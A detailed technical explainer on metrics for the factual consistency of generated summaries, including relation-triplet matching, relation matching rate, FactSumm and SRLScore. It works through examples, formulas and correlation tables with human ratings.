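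The summaries came from a system that Liu, Saleh and colleagues trained to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article (*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, 2018). Its input was the pages that the article cites, plus Google search results with the article itself and close copies removed. The real opening section served as the reference summary. On average, only 59.2% of the words in such a section also occur in the input, compared with 76.1% for a widely used set of news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. Some of the missing words will be paraphrases, but the gold triplets probably include facts that are missing from the input.

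One of the system's summaries gave the actor Peter Duryea's date of birth as April 23, 1907. He was born on July 14, 1939, and the wrong date was apparently that of his father, the actor Dan Duryea. Goodrich and colleagues put the system's rate of factual inaccuracy at about 17%.

### Labelling the training data automatically

The metric uses fixed-schema extraction so that different wordings of a fact give the same triplet. With open extraction, rewording a fact can even swap the subject and object. "That town is the birthplace of Person" gives (town, is the birthplace of, Person) instead of (Person, was born in, town). Goodrich and colleagues took their relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base in which "educated at", for example, has the code P69.

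Training an extractor takes millions of texts with their triplets marked, far too many for people to label. The team used distant supervision, which labels text by looking up facts in a knowledge base. For each Wikipedia article, a program:

1. finds the people, places, dates and other entities, and works out which mentions refer to the same one;
2. treats the topic of the article as the subject and every other entity as a possible object;
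3. looks up each pair in Wikidata, and labels it with the relation listed there or with "no relation".

This produced 2.9 million positive and 34 million negative examples for one type of extractor, and 2.5 million examples for the other.

The labels can be spurious or missing. If Wikidata says that Ana Ruiz was born in Lisbon, an article that only mentions her office in Lisbon will still get the label "place of birth". If Wikidata lacks a fact, an article that states it gets no label for it. For example, Goodrich and colleagues print an article that opens by calling Christopher Simon "an Australian actor and producer". Its labels cover his date of birth, citizenship and place of birth, but not his occupation. One of their extractors correctly returned (Christopher Simon, occupation, actor), and the evaluation counted this as an error.

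### The two extractors

One extractor first recognises the named entities in the text. Then, for each pair of entities that appear in the same sentence, it marks one as the subject and the other as the object. From the marked sentence, a Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, estimates the probability of each relation on the list. Errors in the first step carry over to the second, so if the extractor misses a name, it cannot find any facts about it. It also cannot extract a fact spread over two sentences unless it has linked "he" or "the company" to the right name.

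The end-to-end extractor takes the whole text, with the subject's name placed in front, and outputs a list of triplets in one pass. From "Person1 was born in Country1. He was a painter", it learns to output (Person1, born in, Country1) and (Person1, profession, painter). Its training examples contain only facts about the article's topic, so it is better suited to biographies than to news stories with several protagonists.

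These are their scores against the automatic labels, in %, with exact match:

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation classifier | 63.49 | 68.64 | 65.96 |
| End-to-end | 71.67 | 56.21 | 63.01 |
| End-to-end, without sentences that have no entities | 72.16 | 61.03 | 66.13 |

The end-to-end extractor's F1 score varied widely by relation. It was 96% for dates of birth, 58% for occupations and 54% for members of a film's cast.

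Because the labels were unreliable, Goodrich and colleagues had two people check the supposed false positives in 30 articles. A triplet counted as true only if both agreed that the text implied it. By this standard, 77.8% of the end-to-end extractor's supposed false positives were true, as were 46.6% of the classifier's. If these rates hold for the whole test set, the end-to-end extractor's true precision is about 94% (0.717 + 0.778 × 0.283 ≈ 0.94) and the classifier's is about 80%. Both estimates assume that every triplet labelled as correct was in the text, which distant supervision does not guarantee.

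The same check doesn't help with recall. The end-to-end extractor missed 44% of the labelled facts. Some of those facts may not have been in the text, but a missed triplet can leave a statement out of the score, whether it is right or wrong.

Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The extractors learned from Wikipedia's neutral prose and the kinds of facts common in Wikidata, so they may make mistakes on text in other styles. For example, an extractor that misses a "not" could turn "Solis did not acquire Norvent" into the gold triplet (Solis, acquired, Norvent). Extractors may also fail on "wife" or "husband" where the list has "spouse".

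### The subject-and-relation filter

Because a reference summary leaves out many true facts, Goodrich and colleagues count only claims that it can confirm or refute, and they identify these by subject and relation. With $S$ now standing for the generated triplets and $G$ for the gold set, as in the earlier formulas, the triplets that pass the filter are

$$S'=\{(s,r,o)\in S:\ (s,r,o')\in G\text{ for some object }o'\}$$

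The paper filters the gold set in the same way, but this makes no difference to the result, because two identical triplets always pass on both sides. The score is then

$$\text{factual accuracy}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S'|}=P\cdot\frac{|S|}{|S'|}$$

where $P$ is ordinary precision. Since $S'$ is never larger than $S$, the filter can raise a score but never lower it.

Summary A of the worked example has three generated triplets. The founder triplet passes the filter and matches. The triplet (Solis, based in, Madrid) also passes, because the gold set contains a triplet about where Solis is based, but it counts as wrong. The filter removes (Norvent, acquired, Solis) because the gold set has a triplet about what Solis acquired and one about how many people Norvent employs, but none about what Norvent acquired. The metric therefore does not penalize the reversed takeover, arguably the worst error in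 the summary, and the score is 1/2, compared with a precision of 1/3.

Summary B does even better. The filter keeps its six correct triplets and removes the extra one if no triplet in the gold set has the same subject and relation. Summary B then scores 1, compared with a precision of 0.86.

The filter works best on facts like a date of birth, because a person has only one. If the extractor finds Peter Duryea's dates of birth and death, citizenship and occupation in both texts, all four triplets from the summary pass the filter. If only the date of birth is wrong, the summary scores 3/4.

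The filter produces false alarms when a relation allows several right answers, as many do. Suppose the reference calls Christopher Simon an actor and the summary calls him a producer. Both are true, but the triplets have the same subject and relation and different objects, so the summary scores zero for this fact. Occupation, citizenship, cast member, sports team and place of education were among the ten most frequent relations in the end-to-end extractor's test set, and a person or film can have more than one of each. Even place of birth can cause a false alarm if one text says Honolulu and the other says Hawaii.

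The metric does not count invented facts on matters that the gold set does not cover. If Summary A also said that Solis employs 5,000 people, that its shares trade in New York and that Ana Ruiz was born in Paris, its precision would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, but its factual accuracy would still be 1/2. Many extrinsic hallucinations are of this kind, so a summariser could invent a great deal without lowering its score, as long as it avoided the topics in the reference.

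A summary can also score well by stating few facts. One that states only that Ana Ruiz founded Solis scores 1, although its recall is 1/4. Summary A's score would rise from 1/2 to 1 if it left out the city. If no triplet passes the filter, the score is 0/0, and the paper gives no rule for this case. Evaluators should at least report how many triplets passed, much as Wiseman and colleagues reported the number of extracted records alongside their precision.

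*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling*, which introduced a metric called SRLScore, found that an approximation of the score agreed better with human ratings without the filter. The test used three sets of news summaries that people had rated for consistency with the source article, and both versions used triplets from the same extraction tool. The version with the filter had Pearson correlations with the ratings of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.29. The version without it compared each summary triplet with every triplet from the article, gave partial credit, and had correlations of 0.62, 0.13 and 0.41. Some of that advantage came from a more lenient comparison of words, but with exact comparison of the components the correlations were still 0.59, 0.09 and 0.34.

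This test took the gold triplets from the source article instead of the reference summary, which removes the main reason for the filter. A claim about something the source never mentions is then unfaithful, and dropping it discards evidence. The result therefore counts against using the filter with source triplets, but is less informative about the setting for which Goodrich and colleagues designed it. The test also used a substitute for their extractor. They had announced the release of code and trained models in Google's Tensor2Tensor library, but the 2023 paper reports finding no usable implementation, and the survey by Huang and colleagues lists none.

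Later descriptions often leave the filter out. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) defines the metric as plain precision, and *MQAG* gives the same formula. As noted earlier, both also wrongly take the gold triplets to come from the source document. An implementation based on these descriptions would give Summary A 1/3 instead of 1/2 on the same gold triplets, and would penalise invented facts that the original metric ignores.

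### Scores on deliberately corrupted text

Goodrich and colleagues also ran their metric on the Wikipedia openings with swapped dates, places and people. These swaps had barely lowered ROUGE. In their example, Barack was born on August 4, 1961 in Honolulu and married Michelle on October 3, 1992 in Chicago. In the swapped version, he was born on October 3, 1961 in Chicago and married on August 4, 1992 in Honolulu. Both dates and both places are now wrong, but the two versions contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 would be 100.

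The table gives the results for whole sections. The binary classifier is a simpler extractor that predicts only whether two entities are related, not how.

| Metric | Score on corrupted text |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 97.08 |
| Open extraction | 87.26 |
| End-to-end | 65.44 |
| Relation classifier | 59.30 |
| End-to-end, without sentences that have no entities | 57.10 |
| Binary classifier | 46.75 |
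| "Expected accuracy" | 30.97 |

The metrics with trained extractors clearly respond to errors that barely change ROUGE scores. It is harder to judge how well they estimate the amount of error, because the paper contradicts itself about the last row. It defines "expected accuracy" as the number of corrupted facts divided by the total number of facts, which is an error rate.

If the label is right and the definition is a mistake, 31% of the facts survived, and every metric is too high. The binary classifier is then the closest, at 16 points too high, while the end-to-end extractor is 34 points too high. If the definition is right, 69% of the facts survived. The end-to-end extractor is then the closest, at less than 4 points too low, while the binary classifier is 22 points too low. The test therefore cannot rank the extractors. Even a perfect extractor might not produce either figure, because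 the filter leaves some facts out of the count.

### Agreement with human raters

Corrupted text is artificial, so the team also compared the metrics with human ratings of real output from the summariser. They drew 30 summaries about actors, a topic on which they expected their extractors to do well, and 30 on random topics. Four people rated each summary's factual accuracy from 1 to 5 against the real opening section. The raters were told to ignore any claim that the section neither supported nor refuted. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 for actors and 0.75 for random topics, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

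These are the Spearman rank correlations with the ratings:

| Metric | Actors | Random topics |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.583 | 0.384 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.634 | 0.339 |
| Open extraction | 0.258 | 0.128 |
| Binary classifier | 0.596 | 0.200 |
| Relation classifier | 0.523 | 0.250 |
| End-to-end | 0.645 | 0.314 |
| End-to-end, without sentences that have no entities | 0.668 | 0.453 |

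The end-to-end model agreed best with human judgments on both sets only in the version that skips sentences without entities, though Goodrich and colleagues draw that conclusion about the model as a whole. On random topics, the plain version and both classifiers did worse than all three forms of ROUGE. Open extraction agreed least with human judgments on both sets, though later work has tried it again, comparing summaries with the source article.

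Even the best version of the triplet score predicted these ratings only about as well as ROUGE-2. Its correlation with them was higher by 0.029 for actors and 0.018 for random topics. For random topics, with 30 summaries, its correlation of 0.453 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.70, and ROUGE-2's 0.435 has one of roughly 0.09 to 0.69. Comparing two metrics on the same summaries is more precise than these intervals suggest, because some of the chance variation affects both. But even if the two metrics had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, distinguishing a gap of 0.018 from chance would take about 1,900 summaries.

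The instructions to the raters may have raised ROUGE's correlation with their ratings. Raters gave a summary with no verifiable claims a 1, the lowest rating, so a low rating could mean that the summary was wrong or that it had nothing in common with the reference. ROUGE easily detects the second case. The triplet formula gives 0/0 for a summary with no verifiable claims, and the paper doesn't report how many such summaries there were or how they were handled in the correlations.

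The raters also judged accuracy against the same text that ROUGE compares summaries with. ROUGE-2 agreed far less with the raters of Maynez and colleagues, who judged summaries against the source article. The two studies used different summaries and systems, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the choice of text to judge against probably explains part of the difference. Goodrich and colleagues did not ask their raters to read the cited pages and search results that the summariser worked from, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether the metric measures faithfulness.

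## Open relation extraction compared with the source article

Goodrich and colleagues took their gold triplets from a reference summary. Taking them from the source article instead makes precision a test of faithfulness and requires no reference summary. In *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020) chose the article because even a reference summary may omit important facts.

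When a summary's triplets are compared with those of the source article, recall mostly reflects the length of the summary. Zhu and colleagues' tool extracted an average of 165 triplets from each article in the CNN/DailyMail news set, so a faithful summary with five triplets would have a recall of only about 0.03.

F1 is misleading here. The five-triplet summary has an F1 of 0.06, while one with twenty triplets, half of them wrong, has an F1 of 0.11. When the gold set is this large, F1 depends mostly on how many triplets match and very little on how many don't, so it favours long summaries. Some evaluators use it anyway. In *Podcast Summary Assessment*, for example, Manakul and Gales (2022) scored summaries by F1 against podcast transcripts that averaged 6,375 words.

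### How an OpenIE tool produces triplets

Both teams used Stanford OpenIE, a free program for open relation extraction. It works out the grammar of a sentence, splits it into short clauses that make sense on their own, and removes unnecessary words from them. It then divides each clause into a subject, a relation and an object.

The University of Mannheim's *minie labeling guide*, a manual for grading the output of a similar tool, gives this example: "Bell is a telecommunication company which is based in Los Angeles." The correct triplets are (Bell, is, telecommunication company) and (Bell, is based in, Los Angeles). A tool that attaches the second clause to the wrong noun might return (Bell, is based in, telecommunication company), which the guide marks as incorrect. The same error in extracting triplets from a summary would make a faithful sentence look like a hallucination.

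Even perfect extraction leaves the problem of paraphrase. Huang and colleagues give this example:

| Text | Sentence | Triplet |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Obama was born in Hawaii | (Obama, born in, Hawaii) |
| Summary | Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama | (Hawaii, is the birthplace of, Obama) |

The summary is faithful, but its precision is zero. Giving a third of a point for each component that matches in the same position still yields zero, because all three differ. Ignoring position would raise the score to two thirds, but that rule also gave full credit to the reversed takeover in the worked example. A fixed schema could turn both sentences into (Obama, place of birth, Hawaii).

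An article rarely states the same fact in more than one or two ways, but Gashteovski and colleagues listed 46 acceptable triplets for a single sentence. So although an article contains every fact that a faithful summary could state, it is a very incomplete gold set for exact matching.

### FASum's relation matching rate

Zhu and colleagues built FASum, a summariser that receives the article together with a graph of the triplets that Stanford OpenIE finds in it. To evaluate it, they proposed the relation matching rate (RMR), which sorts each triplet $(s,r,o)$ in the summary into one of three groups:

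- **Correct hit (C):** the article has the identical triplet.
- **Wrong hit (W):** the article lacks that triplet, but has $(s,r,o')$ with a different object or $(s',r,o)$ with a different subject.
- **Miss (M):** anything else.

There are two versions of the rate:

$$\text{RMR}_1=100\times\frac{C}{C+W},\qquad \text{RMR}_2=100\times\frac{C}{C+W+M}$$

RMR₂ is ordinary precision as a percentage. RMR₁ leaves out misses, much as Goodrich and colleagues' subject-and-relation filter leaves out claims the reference doesn't cover, but it also counts a triplet as wrong when only the subject differs. One of Zhu and colleagues' examples shows why this is useful. The article reports that Cristiano Ronaldo scored five goals, but a summariser credited them to Gareth Bale. If the extractor returns (Gareth Bale, scored, five goals), the relation and object match Ronaldo's triplet, so the error counts as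 a wrong hit even if the article has no triplet about what Bale scored.

If the gold triplets for Summary A came from the article, the result would be:

| Triplet in Summary A | Closest triplet in the article | Group |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana Ruiz, founded, Solis) | (Ana Ruiz, founded, Solis) | Correct hit |
| (Solis, based in, Madrid) | (Solis, based in, Lisbon) | Wrong hit |
| (Norvent, acquired, Solis) | (Solis, acquired, Norvent) | Miss |

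RMR₁ is therefore 50 and RMR₂ is 33.3. The reversed takeover is a miss because, when position counts, only its relation matches the article's triplet. RMR₁ excludes it, as the Google metric did.

In the worked example, the Madrid triplet earned partial credit for the two components it shares with the gold triplet. Under RMR₁, those same two components count as evidence that the summary is wrong. Leaving out the city would therefore raise Summary A's RMR₁ from 50 to 100, whereas it lowered F1 under the rule that gives one-third credit for each matching component.

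Wrong hits and misses separate intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations only roughly. The reversed takeover misrepresents the article but still counts as a miss. So does "Solis sold Norvent", because a wrong hit must have the right relation. Faithful paraphrases, such as the one about Hawaii, are also misses, and RMR₂ penalises them as much as invented facts.

These are the average rates on the CNN/DailyMail test set. People also rated the factual consistency of summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. Seq2Seq is FASum without the graph, and UniLM is a pretrained model of the time.

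| System | RMR₁ | RMR₂ | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 53.8 | 32.2 | 2.59 |
| UniLM | 60.0 | 39.6 | 2.65 |
| FASum | 65.0 | 46.0 | 2.74 |

All three columns rank the systems in the same order. However, RMR₂ seems too low to be a believable estimate of faithfulness. It implies that 60% of UniLM's triplets lack support, even though people rated its summaries close to the top of the scale. Most of those triplets are probably faithful statements that the article words differently, or extraction errors.

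FASum's lead may also be partly circular, because its input includes triplets from the tool later used to score it. If the averages behave like pooled counts, about 28% of Seq2Seq's triplets were wrong hits and 40% were misses, against 25% and 29% for FASum. Most of the improvement would then come from fewer misses, and FASum could have achieved some of that by keeping closer to wording that the tool extracts well. Zhu and colleagues checked that FASum was not just copying more of the article by counting new word sequences, but they did this on XSum, the set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and not on CNN/DailyMail. The human ratings suggest that the gain was real, though perhaps smaller than the 14-point difference in RMR₂ implies.

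One result supports the metric. Zhu and colleagues also trained a program to correct wrong names and other details in finished summaries. When it changed UniLM's summaries, raters judged the new version more accurate 31.2% of the time and the old version 20.4% of the time. RMR₂ rose from 39.6 to 40.7, in line with the raters, while the score from FactCC, a trained classifier of factual consistency, fell from 87.2 to 87.0. Zhu and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.43 between RMR and the human ratings, but they don't specify which of the two rates they used or whether they calculated the correlation across summaries or systems.

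### FactSumm's open and fixed-schema scores

The toolkit *FactSumm* (Heo, 2021) made it possible to run both kinds of extraction on the same pair of texts. Its demonstration uses a two-sentence source text in which Lionel Messi is Argentine, was born on 24 June 1987 and captains both Barcelona and Argentina. In the summary, he is Spanish, was born on 24 August 1997 and captains Spain.

Stanford OpenIE returns only (Messi, is, Argentine) and (Messi, is, professional) from the article. It returns (Messi, is, Spanish) and (Messi, is, professional) from the summary. One of the summary's two triplets matches, so the open score is 0.5. The false date of birth and the false national team don't affect the score because OpenIE extracts neither from the summary.

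The example also shows how RMR can count a faithful fact as an error. The article describes Messi as a forward, but the tool did not extract this. If a summary yielded (Messi, is, forward), RMR would therefore count it as a wrong hit, because the article's triplets include (Messi, is, Argentine). Open extraction produces many relations as general as "is", and two different objects of such a relation seldom contradict each other.

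The fixed-schema score looks better at first. It finds seven triplets in each text, of which four match, giving 4/7 or 0.571, and it catches both the wrong nationality and the wrong date of birth. But these are the four matches:

- (Lionel Andrés Messi, employee of, Barcelona)
- (Barcelona, top members/employees, Lionel Andrés Messi)
- (Spanish, top members/employees, Lionel Andrés Messi)
- (Spanish, members, Barcelona)

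The top two matched triplets state the same fact in opposite directions, and the others treat the adjective "Spanish" as an organisation. The other matches occur because the extractor made the same mistakes in both texts. One of the three unmatched triplets gives "Spanish" a date of birth. Counting each sensible fact once would give one match and two errors, for a score of 0.33. A later version of *FactSumm* extracts a partly different set of triplets from the same texts, and the score is again 0.571.

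Heo warned from the start that the open score "may be unstable", citing the Obama and Hawaii sentences as the reason. A later release dropped the open score as "too unstable", according to the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, a service for checking software packages. That release kept the fixed-schema score.

### Agreement with human judgements

In Google's study, which compared open triplets with triplets from the reference summary, they agreed less with raters than any other metric did. *MQAG* tested open triplets against the source article instead, using FactSumm's open score. The paper's own metric, also called MQAG, generates multiple-choice questions about a summary and checks whether the source leads to the same answers. The table gives Pearson correlations with human judgements. The MQAG column is for the version whose question generator was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions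 about Wikipedia articles.

| Test set | Level | Open triplets | ROUGE-1 | MQAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, 235 summaries | Summary | 0.381 | 0.337 | 0.519 |
| XSum, 239 summaries | Summary | 0.131 | 0.012 | 0.407 |
| XSum-H (faithfulness), 2,500 summaries | Summary | 0.019 | −0.050 | 0.324 |
| Podcasts, 15 systems | System | 0.706 | 0.326 | 0.502 |
| SummEval, 16 systems | System | 0.548 | 0.458 | 0.890 |

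XSum-H consists of the annotations by Maynez and colleagues, and SummEval contains CNN/DailyMail summaries that people rated for consistency with the article. Triplet matching did better than ROUGE-1 on all five sets, but its scores on XSum-H were practically unrelated to faithfulness.

XSum is the harder set because its summaries paraphrase much more. One of MQAG's examples is an article about a robbery outside a bank in Glasgow, where three armed men approached two security guards and "threatened them". In the summary, two security guards are threatened during a robbery at a bank in Edinburgh. An extractor might return (three armed men, threatened, them) from the article and (two security guards, threatened during, robbery) from the summary. These triplets would not match even if the summary had named the right city. Because faithful and unfaithful summaries both score close to zero, the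 metric cannot tell them apart. Semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom, is one remedy for changes of this kind.

On CNN/DailyMail, summarisers often copied whole phrases, which match easily and are usually faithful. Copying therefore probably explains some of the correlation of 0.381. ROUGE-1, which doesn't check facts, had a correlation only 0.044 lower.

Matching the components more loosely doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) describes a test on 2,250 summaries in which the scorer replaced pronouns with the names they stood for and accepted two triplets as equivalent if each pair of components had a cosine similarity above 0.6. The scores had a correlation with human judgements of factual errors of 0.16 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.00 on XSum. The correlation may have been lower on XSum partly because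 there were few good summaries to distinguish from the bad, as 92% contained an error, compared with 43% on CNN/DailyMail. The metric was most sensitive to errors within a single statement, such as a wrong name or a wrong relation.

Those two correlations are also low because they leave out differences between systems. The calculation subtracts each system's average metric score and average human rating, then correlates what remains. Without this step, a metric could get a high correlation just by scoring good systems higher than bad ones.

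### Why system-level correlations are higher

A system-level correlation measures only that ability. Let $x_i^j$ be the metric's score for system $i$'s summary of document $j$, and $z_i^j$ the human rating, with $N$ systems and $M$ documents. The two levels are

$$\rho_{\text{system}}=\text{Corr}\left(\left\{\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_i^j,\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_i^j\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

$$\rho_{\text{summary}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j\text{Corr}\left(\left\{x_i^j,\ z_i^j\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

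System-level evaluation averages each system's scores and ratings over all documents, then checks whether the systems with high scores also have high ratings. Summary-level evaluation checks whether the better summaries of the same document get higher scores. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) notes that some researchers instead pool all the summaries without grouping them by document. MQAG's figures for the 235 and 239 summaries must be pooled this way, whatever the formula in its appendix, because each set has summaries from only one system.

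Averaging over documents removes most of the random error. Suppose that a summary's score and rating each equal the system's quality plus an independent error, and that the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of quality across systems. For a single document, the expected correlation between score and rating is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging over 100 documents divides the error variance by 100 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92, but it doesn't make the metric any better at judging a single summary.

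Manakul and Gales measured both levels on the same podcast summaries, which makes the gap easy to see. These are Spearman correlations for their triplet F1:

| Gold triplets from | Systems | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | 16 abstractive | 0.746 | 0.052 |
| Transcript | 16 abstractive | 0.453 | 0.143 |
| Transcript | 16 abstractive and 3 extractive | −0.159 | −0.123 |

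The correlations with the transcript turn negative in the last row because extractive systems copy sentences, so their triplets match, but the assessors gave most of their summaries poor grades. This isn't necessarily a failure of the metric, since a dull extract can be perfectly faithful and the grades covered informativeness and fluency as well as accuracy. For the same reason, MQAG's 0.706 on podcasts is not strictly a correlation with faithfulness.

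The 0.706 correlation is also uncertain. For the abstractive systems, Manakul and Gales obtained a Pearson correlation of only 0.440 from what both papers call triple matching, though they used a different implementation, one more system, and F1 instead of the precision used in MQAG. With 15 systems, the 95% interval for 0.706 is roughly 0.30 to 0.89. The interval for the 0.548 on SummEval is roughly 0.07 to 0.82.

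Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found similar uncertainty for ROUGE-2 on SummEval, where the interval for its rank correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84. They also note that such tests include many easy comparisons between very good and very bad systems, while researchers usually want to know whether a new system is slightly better than the last one. When two systems' ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than half a point, the scores had almost no correlation with human preferences. They did not test triplets, but a high system-level correlation for triplets could hide the same weakness.

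## SRLScore: partial credit by semantic role

As the Obama and Hawaii sentences showed, open extraction can turn one fact into two triplets that don't match. In semantic role labelling, a program marks who did what to whom, when and where for each verb. This avoids the mismatch when only the grammar differs, because the roles describe the event. The agent acts, and the patient is the person or thing affected. Solis is the agent and Norvent the patient in both "Solis acquired Norvent" and "Norvent was acquired by Solis".

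*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (Fan, Aumiller and Gertz, 2023) introduced SRLScore, a metric that uses these roles to compare a summary with its source article. It represents each fact as a tuple of up to seven components: agent, negation, relation (the verb), patient, recipient, time and location. If the article says that Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin, the tuple is (Mueller, none, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin). A sentence with two verbs gives two tuples.

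Role labels account for changes in grammar but not in vocabulary. "Solis bought Norvent" and "Solis acquired Norvent" have the same agent and patient, but their relations are different words.

### How SRLScore gives credit

Let $S$ be the tuples from the summary and $G$ those from the article. SRLScore compares each summary tuple $s$ with every article tuple $g$, one role at a time. The similarity of two phrases, $\text{sim}(s_i,g_i)$, can come from exact match, from ROUGE-1 precision (the share of the summary phrase's words that also occur in the article phrase) or from word vectors, which can also recognise related words. The credit for the pair is

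$$c(s,g)=\frac{\sum_{i\in I(s)}w_i\,\text{sim}(s_i,g_i)}{\sum_{i\in I(s)}w_i}$$

where $I(s)$ is the set of roles that the summary tuple fills and $w_i$ is the weight of role $i$, by default 1/7. The denominator rescales the weights, so that a tuple with only three roles can still score 1. Each summary tuple keeps its best credit, and the final score is the average:

$$\text{SRLScore}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max_{g\in G}c(s,g)$$

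SRLScore is a form of precision with partial credit and no one-to-one alignment. The published program, *SRLScore.py*, uses ROUGE-1 by default and scores a summary 0 if it has no tuples.

Suppose a summary says that Mueller gave Mary the book in Munich instead of Berlin, and gets everything else right. With exact match, five of the six roles it fills match, so its credit is 5/6, or 0.83. With ROUGE-1, the location gets half credit because "in Munich" shares one of its two words with "in Berlin", so the total is 5.5/6, or 0.92.

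| Location in the summary | Exact match | Exact match, no rescaling | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1, no rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| None | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Munich | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Rescaling gives a summary a higher score for leaving out the location than for getting it wrong. Without rescaling, a summary that names the wrong city scores no lower under exact match than one that leaves out the location, and it scores higher under ROUGE-1 because the word "in" still matches.

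The penalty is still small, and it shrinks as the sentence gets longer. A tuple with only an agent, a relation and a location would score 0.67 with the wrong city. If the summary had three perfect tuples besides the original Munich one, its overall score would be 0.96.

A user who cares about places can change the weights. With 0.4 for location and 0.1 for each other role, the credit for Munich falls to 0.56 under exact match. However, these weights also raise the credit for a summary that names the wrong giver, from 0.83 to 0.89.

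Changing the weights can't penalize a missing "not", because the formula counts only the roles that the summary fills. If the article says "Solis will not acquire Norvent" and the summary says "Solis will acquire Norvent", the agent, relation and patient all match and the credit is 1. Adding a "not" that the article lacks does lower the credit, because the summary then fills the negation role and only three of its four roles match.

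### Labelling errors and pronouns

SRLScore relies on a role labeller from AllenNLP, a software library that its developers no longer maintain. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (2026) measured the labeller's recall at 86.6% and its F1 at 86.7%. If errors were independent, it would find all five phrases around "gave" in the Mueller sentence only about half the time, though it probably does better on a sentence this simple. The labeller will also make some of the same errors in both texts, and these will cancel out.

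The labeller numbers most roles instead of naming them, and the numbers mean different things for different verbs. SRLScore always treats the third numbered role as the recipient, although that role can also be an instrument or an attribute. General-purpose language models are not an easy replacement for the labeller. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025), models without task-specific training had F1 scores between 2 and 25. A system that also retrieved relevant information for the model beat the previous best labellers, but by less than one point.

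Pronouns also cause problems because the labeller works on one sentence at a time. If the article contains "He gave Mary a book", the agent is "He" and doesn't match "Mueller". An optional version of SRLScore first runs a coreference program, which groups the expressions that refer to the same person or thing. It then adds a copy of the tuple for every combination of these expressions, so the article also yields a tuple with "Mueller" as the agent. This raised the average processing time on CNN/DailyMail from 2.35 to 19.32 seconds per summary.

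### Correlations with human ratings

Fan and colleagues tested SRLScore on three sets of news summaries. Two come from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), in which three crowd workers judged whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article. A summary's rating is the share of its sentences that the majority judged consistent. The third set is SummEval, where the rating is the average of three experts' scores from 1 to 5.

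These are the Pearson correlations with the ratings. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to the summary given the article. CoCo also uses such probabilities, but masks parts of the text.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, 235 summaries | XSum, 239 summaries | SummEval, 1,600 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
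| CoCo | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| SRLScore | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| SRLScore with coreference | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

SRLScore was significantly better than ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail and SummEval. But after correcting for multiple comparisons, Fan and colleagues found no significant differences on any of the three datasets among the specialised metrics that they could run themselves. They attribute this to the small samples. With 239 summaries, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.32, which includes the XSum results of all the specialised metrics in the table.

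The figures also slightly overstate SRLScore's performance, because Fan and colleagues report whichever similarity function did best on each dataset. With ROUGE-1 as the similarity function on every dataset, SRLScore's correlation on XSum is 0.15.

To see whether the extra roles help, they also ran the metric with only the agent, relation and patient. Each cell below gives the correlation for these triplets, followed by the correlation for all seven roles.

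| Similarity function | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.09 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.15 | 0.41 → 0.43 |
| Word vectors | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.37 → 0.40 |

The seven-role version did better in all nine comparisons. The gain was significant for all three functions on SummEval, only for ROUGE-1 on XSum, and for none on CNN/DailyMail.

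Rescaling the weights mattered at least as much, although the differences between the rescaled and unrescaled versions were not statistically significant. Without rescaling, the seven-role version had correlations of 0.59, 0.09 and 0.38, lower than the best triplet results on each set. This is probably because most sentences leave several roles empty. "Solis acquired Norvent" fills three of the seven, so without rescaling it can score at most 3/7, even if it is entirely correct.

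### What pooling roles over the whole document loses

Fischer, Remus and Biemann (2022), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries*, had already tried semantic roles with a labeller from the same library. They did not keep the phrases of an event together in a tuple. Instead, they merged the labels into broad roles (who, what, whom, when, where, why and how) and pooled all the phrases with the same role across the document. If $S_l$ and $D_l$ are the phrases with role $l$ in the summary and the document, and $L$ is the set of roles, the version that checks the summary's phrases is

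$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{1}{|S_l|}\sum_{p\in S_l}\max_{q\in D_l}\text{sim}(p,q)$$

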